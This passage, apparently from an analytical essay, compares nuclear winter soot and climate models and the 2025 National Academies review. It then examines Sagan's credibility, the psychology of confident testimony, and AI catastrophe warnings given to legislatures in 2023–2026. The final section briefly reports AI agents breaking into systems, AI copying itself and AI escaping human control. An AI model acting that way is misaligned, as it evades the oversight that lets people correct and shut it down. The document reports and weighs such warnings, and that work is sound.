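| Fuel per square metre | about 240 kg | about 9 kg |
| Fraction burned | all | about 4% |
| Fuel burned | about 312 Tg | about 3.7 Tg |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 20 g | 1,000 g |
| Soot produced | about 6.2 Tg | about 3.7 Tg |
| Soot left after rain during the ascent | 5 Tg | not calculated separately |
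| Soot still aloft after the first weeks | 3 to 3.5 Tg in the stratosphere | roughly 0.8 Tg after two months |

The two groups disagree about how much fuel burns and how much soot it produces, as well as how high the soot rises. Toon's group burned about 84 times as much fuel as the Los Alamos team, but the Los Alamos team turned each kilogram into 50 times as much soot. Their totals for soot produced differ by less than a factor of two because these differences happen to nearly cancel.

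The Los Alamos team called its soot yield an upper bound and said it had probably overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. If its fires had yielded 20 grams per kilogram, as Toon's group assumed, the whole war would have produced about 0.07 Tg, too little to affect the climate much however high it rose.

The amount of fuel burned therefore makes the largest difference. It also affects how high the soot rises, because more fuel can release more heat and drive a stronger updraft. The disagreement is partly about how much fuel the city contains and partly about how quickly it would burn. In the Los Alamos simulation with 720 kilograms per square metre, most of the fuel did not burn in time to matter, and the share of soot that reached the stratosphere was still only about 6%. A survey of buildings in Mumbai could settle how much fuel is there, but not how quickly it would burn.

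### A second weapons laboratory

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore simulated the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They used a weather model to calculate how high the smoke from individual fires would rise, then put the soot into a global climate model at those heights. They kept the total soot at 5 Tg and varied the fires.

The Livermore scientists found that the cooling depended on what was burning. According to ZME Science, fires in dense urban areas cooled the globe by 1 to 1.5 °C, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. The Livermore result was therefore close to Robock's with fuel like that in his studies, and close to the Los Alamos result with suburban fuel.

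This study probably assigned too much soot to the suburban fires. It gave them 5 Tg, but with 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre, 100 fires the size of Hiroshima's would produce only about 0.24 Tg at the soot yield that Toon's group used. The urban simulation also favoured high soot levels, because the scientists assumed that every explosion caused a fire like Hiroshima's, not a smaller one like Nagasaki's, and their weather model did not remove any soot by rain. The study supports the claim that intense fires could lift soot high enough to cool the globe, but it did not test whether the war would produce 5 Tg.

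### Why damp air matters

The Los Alamos team had simulated dry air and agreed in 2019 that the effect of water vapour needed more research. Dry air cools by about 10 °C for each kilometre it rises, while the surrounding air is typically about 6 °C colder with each kilometre of height. As a plume of hot smoke rises through cooler air, the temperature difference between them therefore shrinks by about 4 °C per kilometre. To rise from 1 kilometre to the tropical stratosphere, at about 15 kilometres, the plume has to start at least 56 °C warmer than its surroundings. Mixing with cooler air on the way raises that figure.

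In simulations published in 2022, plumes from burning cities were only about 20 to 30 °C warmer than their surroundings at that height. They reached the stratosphere only if water vapour condensed inside them and released enough heat. The researchers then approximated the Los Alamos fire, with about the same amount of fuel. In dry air the soot collected about 5 kilometres up, but at 70% relative humidity it reached 12 kilometres, where the stratosphere began in that simulation.

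This result is a serious problem for the 2018 study because it suggests that, in damp air, even a suburban fire could send smoke to the edge of the stratosphere. But the researchers assumed that the fire burned steadily for an hour. If most of the heat came in the first few minutes, as the Los Alamos team expected, the plume might not rise as far.

Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, simulated a fire that did burn out quickly. Their model was built for wildland fires, so they used a bed of logging debris with 13 kilograms of fuel per square metre. They ignited an area 2 kilometres in radius, which burned out in about four minutes and left a much weaker fire around its edge. They measured where the smoke was after an hour and a half.

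| Conditions | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
|---|---|---|
| Dry air, wind of 0.5 m/s | 15% | 1.3% |
| Dry air, wind of 2.5 m/s | 9% | 0.2% |
| Dry air, wind of 7.5 m/s | 0.01% | none |
| 75% humidity, wind of 2.5 m/s | 31% | 7% |

Humid air raised the share of smoke rising above 12 kilometres more than thirtyfold. A humidity of 75% is about the global average near the ground, so dry air is less typical. The weather could therefore matter as much as the target. No firestorm formed in these simulations, and a dense city would have much more fuel, so the percentages are a better guide to how weather affects smoke than to how much would rise from Delhi.

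Redfern and colleagues also checked whether their fires would run out of oxygen. Air flowed in at up to 15 metres per second, which they judged enough to keep the fuel burning. This is some evidence against the Los Alamos explanation, but their fires had only a small fraction of the 720 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the Los Alamos test.

Damp air also brings rain, and the Los Alamos team argued that rain might remove more than the 20% of soot that Toon's group had assumed, which could cancel the effect of the extra lift. Neither of the studies that added moisture calculated how much soot the cloud droplets would capture. In most of the simulations that the Air Force reviewed in 1988, the loss was below 5% for fresh soot that repels water. Damp air is a reason to doubt the 2018 result, but it doesn't justify adopting the severe one until someone models the lift and the capture of soot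 together and checks the output against real fires.

### What wildfires have shown

Mills and his colleagues placed the soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, partly because smoke had risen that high in simulations of the Hamburg firestorm and a Canadian forest fire. The stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg, but at 16 to 19 over India and Pakistan. All their soot therefore started below the stratosphere, and could get there only if sunlight lifted it before rain removed it. In their model, 60 to 70% of it reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

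Large wildfires, including the Australian fires of 2019–2020, have confirmed that sunlight can lift smoke in this way. In British Columbia in 2017, storm clouds created by wildfires carried smoke into the stratosphere, and sunlight kept lifting it for months. Smoke from a city would probably be darker and so would heat up more.

But fire-driven clouds had already carried the smoke in both plumes very high. The smoke from Kuwait's oil wells had no such lift and stayed low. The wildfires are therefore good evidence about soot that reaches 12 or 14 kilometres, but much weaker evidence about soot that stops at 5.

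The Los Alamos team also cited large forest fires as evidence that significant cooling was unlikely. It regarded the fires that send smoke into the stratosphere as exceptional, and said that nobody yet knew whether burning cities would resemble them. That is a fair reason for caution about using forest fires in British Columbia to predict how a city like Lahore would burn. But the absence of global cooling after a forest fire is little evidence about a war that puts several teragrams of black carbon into the stratosphere, because no recent forest fire has put nearly that much there.

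### What Congress received in 2025

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress asked the National Academies to review the subject. The money came through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories and had helped to fund the Los Alamos study. With access to classified information, the Academies' committee first examined computer models of the smoke. It then reviewed the published research for a public report, which it released on 25 June 2025, more than four years after Congress's request.

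The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not say how any of their four proposed war scenarios, which ranged from 2,000 warheads down to one, would affect the climate. They judged that scientists understand the climate system fairly well but know much less about fires, ecosystems and how people would respond. They said the accumulated uncertainties and the lack of data and tested models "fundamentally constrain" any precise prediction for a given war.

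The report partly supported each side's criticism of the other. The committee found that most models of rising smoke could not represent moisture, clouds and the removal of particles, all of which it thought necessary for accurate projections. Robock and his colleagues had made the same criticism of the Los Alamos study. The committee also advised testing a range of smoke heights, which addressed a weakness of the studies that Robock and Toon had led.

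The committee's main proposal was a series of model comparisons, like those climate scientists use to study global warming. Several groups would run different models with the same inputs, so any difference in the results would come from the models. Fire modellers would find upper and lower limits for the soot, and climate modellers would test that range instead of a single figure. The Los Alamos and Colorado results would have been much easier to compare if the two groups had worked this way. But the committee did not rank its many recommendations, and called their number "daunting".

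Committee members were a little more definite when they presented the report in a webinar. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they said that only the larger wars would be likely to put particles into the stratosphere with global effects, and that whether smaller wars would do so depended on the circumstances. The members also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

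In July 1984, Sagan presented the science of nuclear winter to Congress's Joint Economic Committee and, in the same appearance, recommended deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The hearing was quick and easy to follow, but members had to rely on a witness who was advocating a policy to tell them how uncertain the science was. The 2025 committee examined each stage separately, did not overstate its findings, and gave no advice on how many weapons the country should have.

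The report also told Congress much less. A member who read it would not learn whether a war between India and Pakistan was more likely to cool the globe by a degree or to have no noticeable effect. The academy's 1984 panel had shown that a committee can calculate the consequences of a particular war without hiding its doubts about the figures. A range with a rough probability would have been harder to agree on in 2025, but more useful to someone deciding how much to spend on food reserves or whether to change the war plans.

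Hess wrote that, with millions of lives at stake, governments have an obligation to assume the worst case until researchers resolve the scientific problems. Sagan had used similar reasoning in 1983, but this reasoning doesn't show how much governments should sacrifice as a precaution.

### Whether affiliation explains the findings

Andrew Ross, a historian of the controversy, argued in October 2025 that scientists' positions on nuclear winter generally divide by employer. University scientists and those at civilian agencies have mostly found that a nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have questioned it. Ross thinks this is because the laboratories benefit from a strategy that threatens a first strike, and that threat is less credible if the smoke would also ruin the attacker.

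He also objected to how the laboratories work. He says that the laboratories, which have far more money than university groups, do not collaborate with them, and that civilian scientists learn about the laboratories' research from conferences and publications. He quoted Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos. When asked about falling soot at a committee meeting in September 2023, Dubey moved on to national security and said that scientists needed to be "very even handed". Ross took this to mean that Dubey preferred moderate estimates whatever the evidence showed.

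The pattern Ross describes is real enough to justify checking the laboratories' assumptions closely. A weapons laboratory did choose a target with unusually little fuel for a city and then announced that global cooling was highly unlikely. But Ross's argument does not explain why Livermore, which is also a weapons laboratory, found a cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C from dense urban fires in its 2020 study. Toon, for his part, co-wrote the study by Redfern and colleagues, which found that hardly any smoke would rise high in dry, windy conditions.

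The groups also have less suspicious reasons to differ. Weapons laboratories have long modelled explosions, so they naturally start with the fireball and the fire. Climate scientists are more likely to start with soot already in the air. Each group models the part it knows best in the most detail and simplifies the rest.

Ross's claim that the laboratories do not seek consensus is also too sweeping. In November 2019 Jon Reisner, who led the Los Alamos study, gave a seminar at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where Mills and Bardeen worked. He asked other scientists to help reduce the uncertainties, and reported that his newer simulations had not produced a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton weapon. Civilian scientists have policy aims too. Robock's team, for example, called for arms cuts in 2007.

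Ross accepts that not all criticism of the civilian scientists is dubious and that many uncertainties are real. His strongest point is about who will do the next research. The National Academies recommended that the NNSA convene experts to write new war scenarios and coordinate the mapping of fuel in cities, which would put the agency responsible for the weapons laboratories in charge of some of the most disputed inputs. Publishing the fuel maps and computer code, and letting university groups run the same cases, would protect against bias better than guessing anyone's motives.

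### New measurements and a United Nations panel

Some of the missing data may come from ordinary fires. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Blazing partnerships* (2024) describes how Reisner's team has worked with a firefighters' training academy in New Mexico to study how fires behave. Reisner had already used data from small experimental fires. The laboratory has also been testing whether modern building materials burn, and adding clouds and the chemistry of soot formation to its fire model. Such tests can improve the figures for soot per kilogram burned, but they are far too small to show how a plume several kilometres wide would rise.

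In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scales. The panel's report, due in 2027, will be the first United Nations study of the environmental effects since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the panel, according to Ross, and the United States abstained.

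## What the episode cost, and what studies of credibility show

Overclaiming about nuclear winter could have damaged Sagan's standing, the research, or the case for arms control. There is some evidence that it damaged each, but other causes could explain much of what happened in all three cases.

### The Academy vote of 1992

In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences rejected Sagan for membership. Diamond (1997) reports in *Kinship With The Stars* that Sagan was among the 60 candidates with the most votes in the members' postal ballot. The Academy usually accepts those candidates at its annual meeting without discussion, but this time it held a special vote on Sagan. He needed two thirds of the votes, and Gizmodo's *Why Was Carl Sagan Blackballed from the National Academy of Sciences?* quotes his former student David Morrison as saying that Sagan received barely half.

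Members are supposed to keep elections secret, and the public learned of the vote only because some of them leaked it. Gizmodo reports that one person at the meeting blamed Sagan's television work. In *Popular & Pilloried*, the physicist Benford writes that the astronomers voted for Sagan and that the opposition came from other divisions, notably the particle physicists. Some called Sagan arrogant, and some said his research was not good enough. Benford thinks envy played a part. He later asked a prominent particle physicist what would happen if Sagan came up for election again, and the physicist said the result would be the same.

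Nobody quoted in these accounts blames nuclear winter for the vote, and the case for a connection is circumstantial. The vote came a year after Sagan's Kuwait forecast failed. Morrison (2014), in *Carl Sagan*, a memoir for the Academy, writes that the disputes over nuclear winter made Sagan many enemies, but does not say that those enemies decided the vote.

The complaints about Sagan also predated his work on nuclear winter. Morrison (2007), in *Man for the Cosmos*, writes that Harvard denied him tenure in 1967, when some colleagues thought he promoted himself and pandered to the public. While he was making *Cosmos*, there was an effort to force his laboratory out of its building at Cornell. In 1980, three years before the Parade article, Time magazine reported complaints that he overstated his case and blurred the line between fact and speculation. These complaints might have lost him the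 election even if he had never written about nuclear war.

*Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* reports that Sagan averaged about one peer-reviewed article a month, so the complaint about his research is weak if it concerns quantity. The "Sagan Effect" is some academics' name for their suspicion that colleagues who speak to the public neglect their research.

Fame did not always keep scientists out of the Academy. *Stephen Henry Schneider* (Santer and Ehrlich, 2024) reports that Schneider, another prominent communicator, was elected in 2002. He had helped lower the nuclear winter estimates while Sagan defended them, so the different outcomes are consistent with nuclear winter having hurt Sagan's chances. But the two men also did different research and came up for election ten years apart, and two cases cannot show which difference mattered.

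In 1994 the Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal for his research and his work as a populariser. Not long before his death in 1996, he told an audience of mostly Academy members that speaking to the public had brought him criticism from other scientists, but that few of the disadvantages had been serious. Perhaps he was being tactful, since some of his listeners may have voted against him.

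### A witness the Senate still wanted

The Senate invited Sagan to testify about the greenhouse effect in December 1985, nine months after his clash with Perle. In theAnalysis.news transcript *Carl Sagan testifying before Congress in 1985 on climate change*, Senator David Durenberger introduces him as "a man who needs no introduction". The senators present included Al Gore, whom Seitz quotes as calling nuclear winter too uncertain to justify a change of strategy.

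Sagan was more careful than he had been in July 1984. He said the overall picture was clear, but he named clouds, airborne particles and the ocean's response as open questions. He said he trusted the basic physics because scientists had calculated the greenhouse effect on Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn's moon Titan, and could check their methods against those worlds. They had no similar way to check their methods for smoke from a burning city.

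He ended with advice on policy. He said nobody would take seriously a proposal to stop burning fossil fuels immediately, because the economic consequences would be too severe. He suggested smaller subsidies for those fuels, more efficient use of them, and other sources of energy. This was a much more modest request than asking the superpowers to scrap over 90% of their strategic warheads.

The hearing shows that Sagan still had access to Congress at the end of 1985, despite the dispute over nuclear winter. It took place before Thompson and Schneider published their reappraisal in the summer of 1986 and before the Kuwait forecast failed in 1991, so it cannot show how those events affected his standing.

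His quarrel with Edward Teller did affect his later work on another danger. In 1994 both men attended a conference on the risk of asteroid impacts, and the organisers hoped they would sign a joint statement. Teller refused to consider it, and neither man would share a platform with the other. They had clashed over missile defence as well as nuclear winter, so it is impossible to say how much of the hostility came from the climate claims.

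### Research before and after 1990

At first the controversy brought money into the field. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which coordinated federal research on nuclear winter, gave Los Alamos extra funds after visiting the laboratory, according to *Ocean Modeling History*. The laboratory added its own money, and Robert Malone was able to work full-time on nuclear winter for four years. His group's model showed heated smoke rising into the stratosphere.

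The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory counted scientific and policy publications on nuclear winter and found that they peaked soon after the TTAPS paper. The number then fell quickly, to one or two a year by 1987 and almost none between 1994 and 2006. The count includes only a selection of the policy papers, so it is more reliable for the general pattern than for exact numbers.

The sources of funding also changed. In the 1980s most of the money came from government agencies. The 2007 studies used National Science Foundation grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. Later sources included a Swiss foreign ministry task force, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and the Open Philanthropy Project, a private funder. The National Nuclear Security Administration supported the studies at Los Alamos and Livermore.

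The Applied Physics Laboratory's researchers offer four explanations for the loss of government interest:

- The end of the Cold War made a large nuclear war seem unlikely.
- Nobody could agree on what to do about nuclear winter, and many officials thought deep cuts impractical or dangerous.
- The science remained uncertain.
- The scientists' politics gave some officials an excuse to ignore their results.

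They consider the end of the Cold War the main cause. It cannot explain the first decline, because publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. That decline may not reflect a loss of credibility either. By then the National Research Council and SCOPE had finished their reports, and three-dimensional models had corrected the largest errors in TTAPS. Modellers may have done most of what they could with the computers they had.

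The near silence about nuclear winter after 1994 fits the end of the Cold War better than it fits Sagan's overclaiming, because interest in all nuclear subjects fell. If his overclaiming had been the main cause, other nuclear subjects should have kept more of their audience.

But the Cold War explanation becomes weaker again after 2000. India and Pakistan enlarged their arsenals, North Korea built nuclear weapons, and relations between the United States and Russia worsened. Yet the new climate studies led to no congressional hearings, and Congress did not order another review until the defence act for fiscal year 2021. Officials who remembered the 1980s may have distrusted the subject. They also had a reason for silence unrelated to Sagan. If a government publicises nuclear winter, its enemies might think it is afraid to use its own weapons, which would weaken its deterrent.

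Overclaiming therefore probably contributed to the loss of interest, but nobody has measured by how much. It may also have helped at first. Congress required its first Pentagon report on nuclear winter within about a year of the Parade article, and a quieter announcement might not have led to one so soon.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the arsenals

President Reagan said that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible", according to Burr (2024), who edited a collection of government documents for the National Security Archive. Reagan used the idea to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Sagan opposed. The collection also describes a 1988 study by several government agencies that projected "severe disruption" of food production and distribution. So parts of the government were still examining the wider effects of nuclear war two years after the public heard that nuclear winter was dead.

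The official Soviet position was that scientists had adequately proved nuclear winter and that it would be disastrous for all humanity. This was more definite than anything Sagan told Congress. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union was using the idea for political purposes abroad. The political scientist Leon Gouré told Congress in 1984 that the only policy lesson in Soviet sources was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that nuclear winter had changed Soviet strategy or civil defence. But strategy is largely secret, so the lack of a public sign is weak evidence about what Soviet leaders believed.

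Mikhail Gorbachev told Salon in 2000 that Russian and American models had shown a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us" to act. Smithsonian magazine reports that in 1988 he told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation.

Gorbachev's recollection is the best evidence that nuclear winter research affected policy, because he made the decisions on the Soviet side. But he was speaking more than a decade later and had a reason to present those decisions as moral ones. He did not connect the models to any particular treaty or weapon. The Soviet Union had other reasons to cut its forces, including the cost of the arms race.

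The treaties did not require the cuts Sagan advised. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not limit strategic arsenals. The 1991 strategic arms treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, for a total of 12,000, six times the top of Sagan's published range for the threshold. The danger could still have influenced leaders, but the size of the cuts gives no sign that they used his threshold.

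The Applied Physics Laboratory's researchers found "no definitive evidence" that the theory of nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions. Some nuclear winter scientists have claimed that it was a major factor in ending the Cold War, which the researchers call particularly speculative. The theory's clearest effects on American policy were on research. Congress ordered reports, and a law covering fiscal years 1986 and 1987 required the United States to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies.

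It is also hard to show that overclaiming harmed arms control, because doing so requires a reason to think a more modest claim would have achieved more. Sagan, Reagan and the Soviet government each used nuclear winter to support a policy they already favoured, and they could have done the same with a predicted cooling of 10 °C.

### Schneider's double bind

Schneider gave the best-known account of the pressure that leads scientists to overclaim. He wrote *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (Schneider, 1988) after a summer of heat and drought that journalists had linked to global warming. He welcomed the public's attention but feared that scientists would lose some credibility if the next summer was cold and wet. Sagan took a similar risk in 1991 when he tied nuclear winter theory to an event whose outcome everyone would soon see.

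In a 1989 interview with Discover, Schneider said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including all their doubts. But they are also human beings who want to prevent harm, he said, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. To get it, "we have to offer up scary scenarios" and make "little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added: "I hope that means being both."

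People who quote the passage against Schneider almost always leave out its last sentence. In 1996 Julian Simon, a critic of environmental warnings, went further and wrote in APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, that Schneider had said scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had not said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue had gone to print.

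With the last sentence restored, the passage describes a pressure on scientists without recommending that they give in to it. Schneider hoped scientists could be both honest and effective, and in his reply to Simon he gave some practical advice on how. He said scientists should use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, publish longer accounts for people who want the details, and say whether a probability comes from data or from their own judgement. They should also warn their audience that science can address what might happen and how likely it is, but that deciding what to do is a choice about values.

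His own metaphor in 1988 was a set of dice with about 120 faces, each standing for a kind of weather. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. A single hot summer cannot prove that the dice are loaded, but waiting for proof means accepting more warming. Sagan's comparison of the superpowers to two men standing in gasoline conveyed only urgency.

Sagan published longer accounts in Foreign Affairs and Science. A longer account helps only if the short version agrees with it, and his description of the cold in Parade did not.

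Schneider was mainly describing television, where a scientist might get twenty seconds. A congressional witness can submit a written statement and answer questions, and the Joint Economic Committee spent two days on nuclear winter. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for leaving doubts out of testimony.

### When a confident witness is wrong

The double bind exists only if audiences prefer confident speakers. Psychologists have found that this preference depends on whether the audience learns how accurate the speaker was.

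*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses in a fictional court case. Witnesses were either sure or unsure of their statements, and some turned out to have made a mistake. A mistake hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been sure of the mistaken point, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible than the confident one. The psychologists concluded that people consider calibration, or how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

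Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found a limit to this effect in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*. In their first study, participants knew how accurate their advisers had been. They gave low ratings to confident advisers who were wrong, but confidence helped those who were accurate. In the second study, where information about accuracy was either unavailable or costly, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser seemed confident, which made them less likely to discover mistakes.

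The second study is closer to the position of Congress in 1984. Nobody can check a forecast of nuclear winter without a nuclear war, and few members could judge a climate model for themselves, so a confident witness may gain influence and face no penalty for years. The Kuwait fires were more like the first study, because measurements showed within months that Sagan was wrong.

The revisions of the later 1980s reduced the predicted cooling without ruling out a nuclear winter. After these revisions, a legislator who had heard Sagan call the calculations "conservative" would have had more reason to feel misled than one who had heard him give a range.

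### Stated uncertainty and policy advice

Speakers seem to lose little trust when they give a range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website (*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, 2020). Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers.

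This favours a witness who says "10 to 25 degrees" over one who says only that the cooling is uncertain. But the participants read about existing facts, not a forecast of the effects of a war that has never happened. A legislator might reasonably doubt that an estimate is any use if its range is as wide as the one TTAPS gave for optical depth in 1990.

Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested how advocacy affects a scientist's credibility in an experiment with 1,235 Americans. Each participant read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of findings to a call for a specific policy. Participants rated his credibility about equally high for five of the statements, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated it lower when he called for more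 nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the statements.

So advocacy did not always reduce credibility, and the effect seems to have depended on the policy. The experiment cannot show why nuclear power was different. Participants may have disliked it, or not expected a climate scientist to recommend it. Sagan's proposal to scrap most of the country's strategic warheads was much more drastic than either policy, and he made it during a political fight over a nuclear freeze.

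Taking sides between political parties appears to be riskier. In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told some of 4,260 participants that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who heard this trusted Nature much less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Supporters of Reagan's weapons policy may have heard Sagan's advice as opposition to their side, even though it was not an endorsement of a candidate.

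More recently, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society Across 68 Countries*. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to take a greater part in policymaking. But someone can want this in general and still distrust a particular scientist who recommends a policy they oppose.

### From volunteers to legislators

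These studies tested members of the public, who had no vote on the policies in question. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) gives some reason to think politicians would react similarly. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that scholars had exaggerated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. But his comparison covers political decisions in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how legislators judge a scientific witness.

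Legislators also have help that the volunteers lacked. Their staff can check a witness's record, and they can call a second witness or ask for an audit, as Congress did when the General Accounting Office reviewed nuclear winter in 1986. A member who opposes the witness's policy has a strong reason to find and publicise mistakes. This makes accuracy easier to check, so a confident error may damage credibility more in Congress than in the second study by Sah and her colleagues.

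A member who already supports the policy has less reason to look for errors in the testimony. Kennedy and Hatfield, for example, would still have had other reasons for wanting a freeze if the estimated cooling had been smaller. An error may therefore mainly harm the witness's influence with opponents and undecided members, whose votes a major change in weapons policy would need.

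## AI catastrophe warnings before legislatures, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the US Senate began to hear warnings about artificial intelligence. Much like Sagan's audience, senators heard witnesses describe a disaster that nobody had seen, and few could judge the technical case themselves. But some of these witnesses ran the companies building the technology, and one of them gave a date that has since passed.

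### Two Senate hearings in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoting Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked what his biggest nightmare was, Altman talked about jobs.

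Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of current AI, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". His answer gave no date or probability and did not mention extinction. Altman's warning to the Senate was weaker than his earlier ones, whereas Sagan had made stronger claims to the public than the scientific paper did.

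Altman suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Marcus was more worried about false information and bad advice from existing systems. He thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, was not close, and suggested it might be 50 years away. He wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, much as drugs must go through clinical trials. He also said the money at stake was a reason not to take the companies at their word.

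The subcommittee heard three more witnesses on 25 July. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, said that human-level AI could arrive "within a few years or decades", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, for work on the methods behind modern AI. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) says that all three winners had revised their estimates, but at the hearing he named only himself.

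Bengio gave a more specific forecast to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. He expected direct threats from misuse within one to three years and loss of control in perhaps as little as five, "with great uncertainty". He asked the Senate for licences, much more safety research, and secure laboratories to develop defences against AI that escapes control.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave no date. He said that language models such as ChatGPT were only one piece of the puzzle of general intelligence, and that nobody yet knew how it fitted. Like Bengio, he supported licensing. He also wanted a switch that would shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

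The third witness was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He warned about biological weapons and gave a time frame of two to three years.

### From closed forums to the Security Council

Much of the Senate's next work on AI took place in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums where technology executives spoke to senators. Reporters and the public could not assess what the executives claimed there, so outsiders cannot now compare those claims with what happened later.

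By May 2025 senators were hearing more about competition with China. After Altman and three other executives testified to the Commerce Committee, its chairman, Ted Cruz, said all four had agreed that European-style regulation would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Cruz opposes such regulation, so his summary may be slanted. A licence for only the most powerful models could also be much lighter than European law. But if Cruz was right, Altman's emphasis had changed a lot in two years.

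In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public panel at the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that the four panellists discussed an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. All four thought warnings like his were not overstated. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said the risk of civilisation collapsing if AI went unregulated was probably "a lot higher than 20%". These were personal judgements, and humanity's survival would not refute them, because even a 20% chance of extinction leaves an 80% chance of survival.

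Hinton himself spoke to members of Congress in September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, had announced a closed session for 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents that July. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which cites NBC News, Hinton was asked how long lawmakers had to act and answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control "unless we do something".

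Hinton's year is a deadline for passing laws. If Congress does nothing and no disaster happens by September 2027, he could still say that one had become harder to prevent. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* instead reported that humans had about a year to control AI, which sounds more like a forecast. Hinton wanted development to slow down. Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. A Democrat and a Republican in the House had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems.

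Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. The council is not a legislature, but its members could act on the warnings. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Amodei said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common testing standards, better ways to verify compliance and international reporting of serious incidents.

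Altman called for international cooperation and democratic control. He rejected both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. Bengio told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he also disputed the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race, saying they had chosen to race. The United States opposed a global regulator.

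Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, gave the boldest probability at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. He said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control to AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He gave no probability for extinction itself. OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언* quotes two versions of his reason. The weaker version, that developers "don't fully control" the systems they build, is much easier to defend than the stronger one, that they do not yet know how to control any AI system.

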